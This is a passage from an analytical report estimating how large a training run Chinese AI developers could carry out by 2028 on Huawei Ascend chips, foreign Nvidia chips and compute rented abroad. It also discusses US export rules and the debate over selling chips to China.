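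Huawei claims 35% for clusters of 100,000 chips and says the earlier figure was 20%. The table gives results for both, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP, on the assumption that the 950DT and 960DT are half as fast in FP16 as in FP8.

| Cluster, running for 100 days | FP8 at 35% | FP8 at 20% | FP16 at 35% | FP16 at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 910Cs | no FP8 | no FP8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 950DTs | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
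| 100,000 960DTs | 6.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 200,000 960DTs | 12 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 512,000 960DTs | 31 | 18 | 15 | 8.8 |

The 35% utilisation assumed in the FP8 column is probably too high. Suppose a cluster training in FP16 reaches 35% utilisation. Out of every 100 seconds, it does the equivalent of 35 seconds of full-speed arithmetic and loses the other 65. Switching to FP8 halves the 35 seconds to 17.5. If none of the lost time shrinks, the same work now takes 82.5 seconds and utilisation falls to 17.5 ÷ 82.5, or 21%. This is the worst case, because FP8 also reduces some of the data that chips exchange. But Huawei's published measurements all come from chips without FP8, so nobody outside the company knows how much of the gain the 950DT will deliver.

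The formula also assumes that the cluster makes progress on all 100 days. Cunningham accounts for lost time separately, assuming that Meituan's 50,000-chip cluster ran at 30% utilisation but made progress only 40% to 75% of the time. Multiplying the two gives an effective utilisation of 12% to 22%.

Cunningham's estimate for the 950DT is lower than most of those in the table. In it, 50,000 chips would take 49 days to complete a training run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimated training compute of Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. At that rate, 100,000 chips would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a third of the figure for FP8 at 35% utilization.

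### The clusters compared with supply

A cluster of 100,000 950DTs would take about two fifths of the 240,000 that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make with Chinese memory in 2026. In 2027 it would take about 11%, if memory production grows as forecast. The 512,000-chip cluster would have the computing power of about 517,000 H100s, roughly half of what Epoch AI projects for all of Huawei's 2028 output with Chinese memory.

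A developer that obtained 20% of that year's output would have about 200,000 Ascend 960DTs. It could complete a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 35% utilisation, or about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 20% utilisation.

However, the chips would arrive too late for a run that finishes in 2028. Cottier and Bye (2026) assume in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that four months pass between a chip's sale and its deployment. A run that begins on the last day of 2028 could therefore use only chips sold by the end of August, about 60% of the year's forecast output.

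A developer can make up for this by keeping chips from earlier years. According to Cottier and Bye, Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026. One fifth of the 910Cs would be enough for 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in FP16 at 20% utilisation, or 4.4 × 10²⁶ at 35%. These chips rely heavily on foreign memory and TSMC dies, so the run they would allow today depends more on foreign factories than on Chinese ones.

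### How much one developer can gather

For comparison with the 20% share, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving combined. A leading Chinese developer could have a larger share of China's smaller supply, but it would have many competitors.

Huawei's remarks suggest how much labs will compete for its chips. David Wang said in September 2026 that clusters of 100,000 chips would soon be standard for training leading models, according to 李. 虎嗅网 says leading Chinese labs need around 200,000 chips each, and quotes Liao as expecting six or seven such labs within two years. Seven labs would need 1.4 million chips, but Chinese memory would be enough for only about 1.1 million 950DTs in 2026 and 2027 together, even if CXMT kept to schedule. Huawei therefore couldn't equip all seven by the end of 2027, even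 if it sold nothing to anyone else. Xu expects the worldwide shortage to end around 2029 and China's to last somewhat longer.

These labs may not need 200,000 chips for the arithmetic of a single run. Liao expects them to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters. If a 10-trillion-parameter model used the same fraction of its parameters per token as Kimi K3, about 370 billion would be active. Training it on 35 trillion tokens, the size of Meituan's training set, would take about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, 200,000 950DTs would finish that in 13 days. A 40-trillion-parameter model would take 52 days. Liao explains that the cluster also needs enough memory for such large models. A lab would presumably also want to use more data and run many experiments.

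The largest known sites and orders are within reach of these sizes:

- **Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia.** Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that this data centre has 123,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend 910Cs, possibly belonging to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That is about 160,000 chips, or 18% of all the 910Cs sold by March 2026. Together they could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 20% utilisation.
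- **Horinger, Inner Mongolia.** Huawei's own site has about 105,000 910Cs, 11% of the stock by Cottier and Bye's estimate, but probably divides them among many customers. Epoch AI expects another building there to open in early 2028. It has room for 100,000 Ascend 950s, though at the area's usual occupancy it would hold about 76,000.
- **DeepSeek's order.** The 160,000 950DTs would equal about 18% of the number that Chinese memory should allow in 2027. But DeepSeek wants them for serving users and has no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Delivery could take more than a year, as the Chinese-language site 华侨网's *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为昇腾950DT* (2026) reports.
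- **Zhipu's data centre.** The AI developer Zhipu is already training its GLM models at a site with domestic chips and a planned capacity of about 1 gigawatt, according to 华侨网. At the power per chip implied by Epoch AI's figures for the new Horinger building, a full gigawatt would run about 560,000 950DTs. Zhipu is therefore likely to run out of chips long before it runs out of power.

Epoch AI projects that the Ulanqab site will reach 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027. That would take about 510,000 910Cs, more than half of all sold by March 2026, and by then Huawei will have little suitable memory left to make more. The later buildings will therefore need newer chips or take longer to fill.

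The government could raise one developer's share by directing chips to it, much as it reportedly reserves SMIC's wafers for Huawei. So far, public investment has also gone into smaller clusters. Shenzhen has built one with 14,000 PFLOPS, according to 华侨网. That would be about 17,500 910Cs if the figure is for FP16.

### How much of its compute a developer can put into one run

A developer that owns 200,000 accelerators will rarely use all of them on one model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the example of OpenAI when it had about 500,000 GPUs. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and a researcher at Epoch AI said tying up half the total for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI needed the rest for experiments and for serving its users, which took up 44% of its compute by one estimate.

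Cunningham estimates that the final training run uses a fifth or less of the compute a developer devotes to a new model, with the rest going to trial models, data tests and post-training. If 44% of the hardware serves users and a fifth of the remainder goes to the final run, that run gets 11% of the year's computing time, or the equivalent of every chip for 41 days. The developer with 20% of Huawei's 2028 output would then reach about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, rather than 1.2 × 10²⁷.

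Chips from other Chinese companies can help indirectly. Developers can't easily combine Cambricon and Ascend chips in one synchronised run, because the chips use different software, networks and number formats. But Cunningham points out that the other chips can handle experiments, fine-tuning and serving, which leaves more Ascends free for the main run.

A developer could also train longer. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that the largest could last a year by around 2029. A 200-day run would double every figure in the table above.

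Very long runs have a cost, because an early start ties the developer to older chips and methods. If these improve by a constant factor each year, a run that has to end on a fixed date achieves an amount proportional to:

L × e^(−gL)

Here L is the length of the run in years and g is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement. The best length is 1 ÷ g, which is 11 months if the yearly improvement is threefold and just under 7 months if it is sixfold. Doubling the 100 days would therefore be reasonable, but a developer would gain little by training for more than a year.

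### Reinforcement learning on weaker chips

Reinforcement learning lets a developer improve a model with chips that are poorly suited to pretraining, because most of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which each copy of the model can do independently. A developer can generate the attempts on 950PRs, older 910Bs or chips from other companies, then send the results to a smaller cluster, which updates the model and is the only part that needs a fast network between all its chips.

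DeepSeek's order could therefore matter for training even if the company uses the chips only to run models. In a leaked talk to investors, its founder reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham estimates that these could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with the company's largest model. A fleet of 160,000 could process about ten times as many, which is roughly as much text each day as Meituan's whole training set, although the total includes prompts as well as the model's answers. Outside peak hours, DeepSeek could use some of this capacity to generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

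This work adds little to a run's FLOP. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, compared with six for training on it, and the chips are idle most of the time while data moves from memory. If 200,000 950PRs generated attempts for 100 days at 5% of their peak speed, they would add about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of what the same chips would do in pretraining at 10% of peak. The more a developer relies on reinforcement learning, the less useful the FLOP ceiling is for judging how capable its models can be.

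### Training across several sites

A run can also span several data centres. Epoch AI reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were trained across several clusters. The simplest method is to give each site a full copy of the model, as developers already do for groups of chips within one cluster.

The sites would have to exchange a large but manageable amount of data. Each of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters needs a two-byte correction, so each site has to send 3.2 terabytes per step. If a step takes 17 seconds, as it did in Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE run, the connection has to carry about 1.5 terabits a second. Modern long-distance optical cables can carry several times that. Developers can also reduce the traffic by combining the corrections less often, at some risk to the quality of the model.

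Horinger and Ulanqab are less than 200 km apart and together have about 204,000 H100-equivalents. At 20% utilisation in FP16, a joint run could reach 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Persuading both owners to stop their other work would be the harder problem.

China has also built a distributed computing network that links 40 cities. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports a claim that the network achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services, and the figure means little unless we know the size of the model and how often the sites exchanged data. Google's and OpenAI's experience is much better evidence that distributed training works.

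### Low, central and high cases

The cases below are for a 100-day run that starts by the end of each year, using chips sold by the end of August. They assume that the developer trains either in FP16 on Huawei's existing 910Cs or in FP8 on its 950DTs and 960DTs with Chinese memory, whichever allows the larger run.

We based the range for the share of chips used in one run on known clusters. Meituan's 50,000 accelerators would be about 8% of all 910Bs if they were that model, as Cunningham thinks likely. The Horinger cluster has 11% of the 910Cs, and the Ulanqab cluster has about 18%. The low and central cases use 5% and 10%, because a developer needs some of its chips for other work. The high case uses 20%, which would require a developer to have an unusually large share of the chips or strong government support.

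The low case uses the bottom of Cunningham's utilisation range. The central case uses Huawei's earlier 20%, which is close to the 18% that Cunningham's estimates imply for Meituan's run. The high case uses Huawei's unproven 35%.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM output compared with the forecast | one year late | six months late | on schedule |
| Share of the stock used in one run | 5% | 10% | 20% |
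| Utilisation, including lost time | 12% | 20% | 35% |
| 910Cs in stock, all years (0.8 PFLOPS each in FP16) | 900,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| 950DTs in service at the end of 2027, in H100-equivalents | 50,000 | 170,000 | 380,000 |
| 950DTs and 960DTs in service at the end of 2028, in H100-equivalents | 380,000 | 690,000 | 1.15 million |
| **Largest run starting by the end of 2026, FLOP** | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |
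| **Largest run starting by the end of 2027, FLOP** | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| **Largest run starting by the end of 2028, FLOP** | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |

The largest possible run hardly grows between 2026 and 2027. In the low and central cases, the 910Cs that Huawei built with foreign memory still allow a larger run at the end of 2027 than all the 950DTs it has made with Chinese memory. The 950DTs don't clearly overtake the 910Cs until 2028, and in the low case they barely match them even then.

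The low and high columns each combine several assumptions that err in the same direction, so the true figure is more likely to be near the middle. The high case for 2028 also requires the developer to use 950DTs and 960DTs in the same run, giving the slower chips less work. With 960DTs alone, the run would be about half as large.

The table leaves out the 950PR, which has no HBM. If Huawei had 750,000 of these in service by the end of 2027, a tenth of them could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 20% utilisation, almost the same as the 910Cs. The 950PRs would matter more if CXMT fell further behind, or if a developer wanted to pretrain on them and keep its HBM-based chips for other work.

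The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The central case for 2028 is about half that figure, and the high case is almost three times that figure. Leading American companies have probably gone well beyond Grok 4 since then without publishing the figures. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a single site that is already running, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents. That is enough for almost 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days of FP8 training at 35% utilisation, more than six times the high case for 2028.

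## Foreign chips and rented compute as additions to domestic supply

Foreign chips provide about two thirds of the computing power that Chinese companies can use. By ChinaTalk's count, China has 1.8 million H100-equivalents within its borders, half of them foreign, and Chinese firms can use about another million in data centres abroad. Foreign chips have therefore filled much of the gap in domestic supply over the past few years. They may fill less of it in 2027, because Nvidia has stopped its licensed sales to China and a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts what Chinese companies can rent.

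### Nvidia chips already in China

The foreign half of the chips inside China comes to about 900,000 H100-equivalents. H20s account for 224,000 of that, and faster accelerators account for the other 680,000 or so. Chinese companies bought some of these faster chips, such as the H800, legally, and smugglers brought in others.

The number of Nvidia cards sold in China overstates how much computing power they add. Nvidia sold 2.2 million there in 2025, but if all of them were H20s, their combined arithmetic speed was only that of about 330,000 H100s. Huawei sold far fewer cards, but by SemiAnalysis's figures they were equivalent to about 560,000 H100s. The H20 is also much better suited to reinforcement learning than to pretraining.

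Owners would keep these chips if export policy changed, but the change could stop them from buying replacements. This supply would then shrink as accelerators fail and become outdated.

Nobody could use all of these chips in one run, because they belong to competing companies and differ in speed, memory and networking. A developer with a tenth of the faster chips in a single cluster could do about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, training in FP16 at 20% utilisation. This matches the central case for an Ascend run starting by the end of 2026. Known Chinese runs are much smaller. On the same assumptions, a run the size of Kimi K3's would need about 14,000 H100s.

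### Licensed H200 sales

The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so each one counts as one H100-equivalent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made sales to China possible in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which officials consider each application individually, subject to security conditions. The US government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff.

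Deliveries to China were small. The first H200s shipped in the quarter to 26 July and made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026), which puts them below $890 million. In the following quarter, licensed sales to China rose to $2.4 billion, about 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue given in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

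Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, told investors on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She didn't explain why. Nvidia also assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter, but that proves little by itself, because it made the same assumption in August and then sold $2.4 billion worth there.

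At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the two quarters' sales come to at most 110,000 H200s. Reuters, as cited by AsiaOne, reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If all ten approved buyers obtained that many, the total would be 100,000, which is close to the sales-based maximum and about an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 2026 output.

Reuters also reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve their import to the mainland. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $18 billion, more than five times all the licensed sales Nvidia has reported. Nvidia may not have recorded them as sales to China yet, other companies may have bought them elsewhere first, or Reuters' sources may have given too high a figure.

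Both governments have kept sales low. Washington limited the number of buyers and added the tariff, while Beijing restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. If the Hong Kong figure is roughly right, Beijing's restriction has recently mattered more than Washington's limits, since it is holding back several times as many chips as Nvidia has delivered under licence. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in November, but by early December there was no public sign that their talks had changed either side's policy on chip sales.

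A company with 10,000 H200s could do about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days of FP8 training at 20% utilisation, somewhat more than the training compute of Kimi K3. If the ten approved buyers shared the Hong Kong chips equally, each would get 60,000, enough for about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These chips would be easier to combine than China's older Nvidia stock, because they are all one type and run CUDA.

### Smuggled accelerators

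Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. If ChinaTalk's total for foreign chips is right, subtracting the H20s leaves 680,000 H100-equivalents. That remainder includes legally bought chips, so smuggled chips must account for less than that.

The biggest known case involves Megaspeed. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that the company made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and writes that some of the chips it bought may have gone to China. At $30,000 per H200, $12 billion would buy 400,000 H100-equivalents, which is an upper limit on what the deals could have added inside China. Complete servers cost more per chip, and any chips that stayed abroad and served Chinese customers from there count as rented compute.

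US law bars Chinese companies from buying these chips without a licence, so large developers with foreign investors or customers take a risk by using them. Buying a few servers at a time from smugglers also makes it difficult to assemble thousands of matching accelerators with a fast network. A large intermediary could order whole clusters, so the Megaspeed case matters more for training than the number of small smuggling rings.

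Enforcement could cut off new deliveries at any time, though its strength is uncertain. House Democrats are seeking records on a semiconductor investigation in Singapore that involves Nvidia and want to know whether officials mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Chips already delivered will keep working, but their owners can't count on Nvidia for repairs.

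### Computing rented in data centres abroad

The figure of about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad is very uncertain. ChinaTalk's range for all the compute Chinese firms can use is so wide that the part abroad could be anywhere from near zero to about 3 million.

Rented compute is the easiest of the four sources to use for a very large run, because an operator outside China can buy Nvidia's newest accelerators and install them as a single cluster. A cluster of 100,000 B300s could do about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days of FP8 training at 20% utilisation, more than three times the central case for an Ascend run in 2028. The cluster would be equivalent to about 227,000 H100s, or nearly a quarter of ChinaTalk's central estimate for all the compute Chinese firms can use abroad.

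The new US rule targets this kind of cluster. Johnson reports that its stated purpose is to make it harder for companies based in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.

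The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. In 100 days of FP8 training at 20% utilisation, they could do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a ninth of the estimate for Kimi K3.

A developer can't avoid the limit by splitting a run between several small sites, because the rule adds together data centres that are linked to share work. The limit also applies when an operator that bought chips for other customers later rents them to Chinese customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exclusion.

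The rule is weaker against clusters that Chinese companies already use. Their operators have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and those that don't may "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to operators that want to buy more Nvidia chips, but much less so to those that already have all they need. Enforcement also depends on operators finding out who ultimately owns their customers. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

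The rule may still change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold, among other points. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the announcement by BIS (2026), and it came out just before Trump's talks with Xi. Because the White House directed the rule so closely, it could quickly tighten it or trade it away.

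| Source | H100-equivalents | Who may use it | Could it form one large cluster? | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster foreign chips in China, including smuggled ones | about 680,000 | their owners, legally if they bought them legally | partly, as types and owners vary | existing chips stay, but owners can't easily replace them |
| H20s in China | 224,000 | their owners | yes, but weak for pretraining | same |
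| H200s delivered under licence | up to 110,000 | ten approved buyers | about 10,000 per company so far | sales have stopped |
| H200s reported in Hong Kong | 600,000 | nobody on the mainland yet | yes, about 60,000 each if ten buyers shared them | depends on Beijing |
| Rented abroad | about 1 million, very uncertain | licence needed above about 760 H100s per site | yes, most easily | existing customers at risk from February 2027 |

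### The dispute over selling chips to China

Supporters of strict controls argue that Huawei's weakness makes foreign sales decisive. The clearest version of this argument is the Council on Foreign Relations' estimate, mentioned earlier, about three million H200s. That many H200s would equal nearly all of Huawei's projected output from 2026 to 2028, about 3.4 million H100-equivalents if it also makes 750,000 of the slower PR chips each year. American permission could therefore have given Chinese developers the equivalent of almost three years of Ascend production in a single year.

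This argument holds only if Huawei's production stays limited by something money can't fix quickly. The HBM shortage suggests it will for the next two years. As long as Huawei sells every chip it makes, a Chinese company that can't buy an H200 has to pay more for an existing Ascend or go without, because its demand doesn't increase Huawei's output.

The argument for selling chips to China is that withholding them gives Huawei customers and developers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. Nvidia has an interest in that view, but this doesn't make the argument wrong. Developers who have to use Ascend find its faults, write code for it and help close CANN's gap with CUDA. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would cost about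 $18 billion at the price assumed above, one and a half times the AI chip revenue Huawei reportedly expected in 2026. If Chinese companies spend that money on domestic chips instead, it can pay for new factories and better memory.

China doesn't have enough memory for Huawei to make several million accelerators a year in the near term. Huawei would need to make that many to supply the Chinese market without foreign chips. Some supporters of chip sales to China argue that it could, and that export controls therefore deny China very little. The White House reportedly considered estimates of output that high when it approved H200 sales.

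The argument about customers and developers requires production to rise with demand, though production needn't be high today. Evidence for it would be buyers paying in advance for CXMT's expansion, CXMT's yields improving faster as its orders grow, and developers continuing to choose Ascend when they could get Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's large order for 950DTs shows strong demand, but it doesn't show that production will rise to meet it. So far the effect on software is easier to see than the effect on output, since outsiders now make up a majority of CANN's developers.

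Both arguments could be right over different periods. Withholding chips probably reduces the computing power available to Chinese developers through 2028 and may strengthen Huawei after that. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which period matters more.

Beijing's import limits complicate both positions. They weaken the case that American permission would keep Chinese customers with Nvidia, because China restricted purchases after Washington had allowed them. But with those limits in place, approving three million H200s wouldn't necessarily put that many in Chinese data centres. Advocates of sales can reply that years of changing American rules gave Beijing good reason to stop relying on Nvidia.

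### What Ascend output limits

If foreign supply ends, the new computing power that Chinese developers can count on is limited to what Ascend production provides, plus a smaller amount from other Chinese chipmakers. Even Ascend production is only partly secure while Huawei depends on smuggled or stockpiled foreign memory. Chips already in the country add to the total for as long as they last.

Ascend output limits the largest Chinese training run only if no developer can gather a bigger cluster of foreign chips. That currently depends on two political decisions. If the US rule fails to stop large rentals, a Chinese developer could train abroad on a cluster much larger than any Huawei is likely to supply by 2028. If Beijing lets in the H200s reported to be in Hong Kong, a company with 60,000 of them could do a run in 2027 almost as large as the central case for Ascend in 2028.
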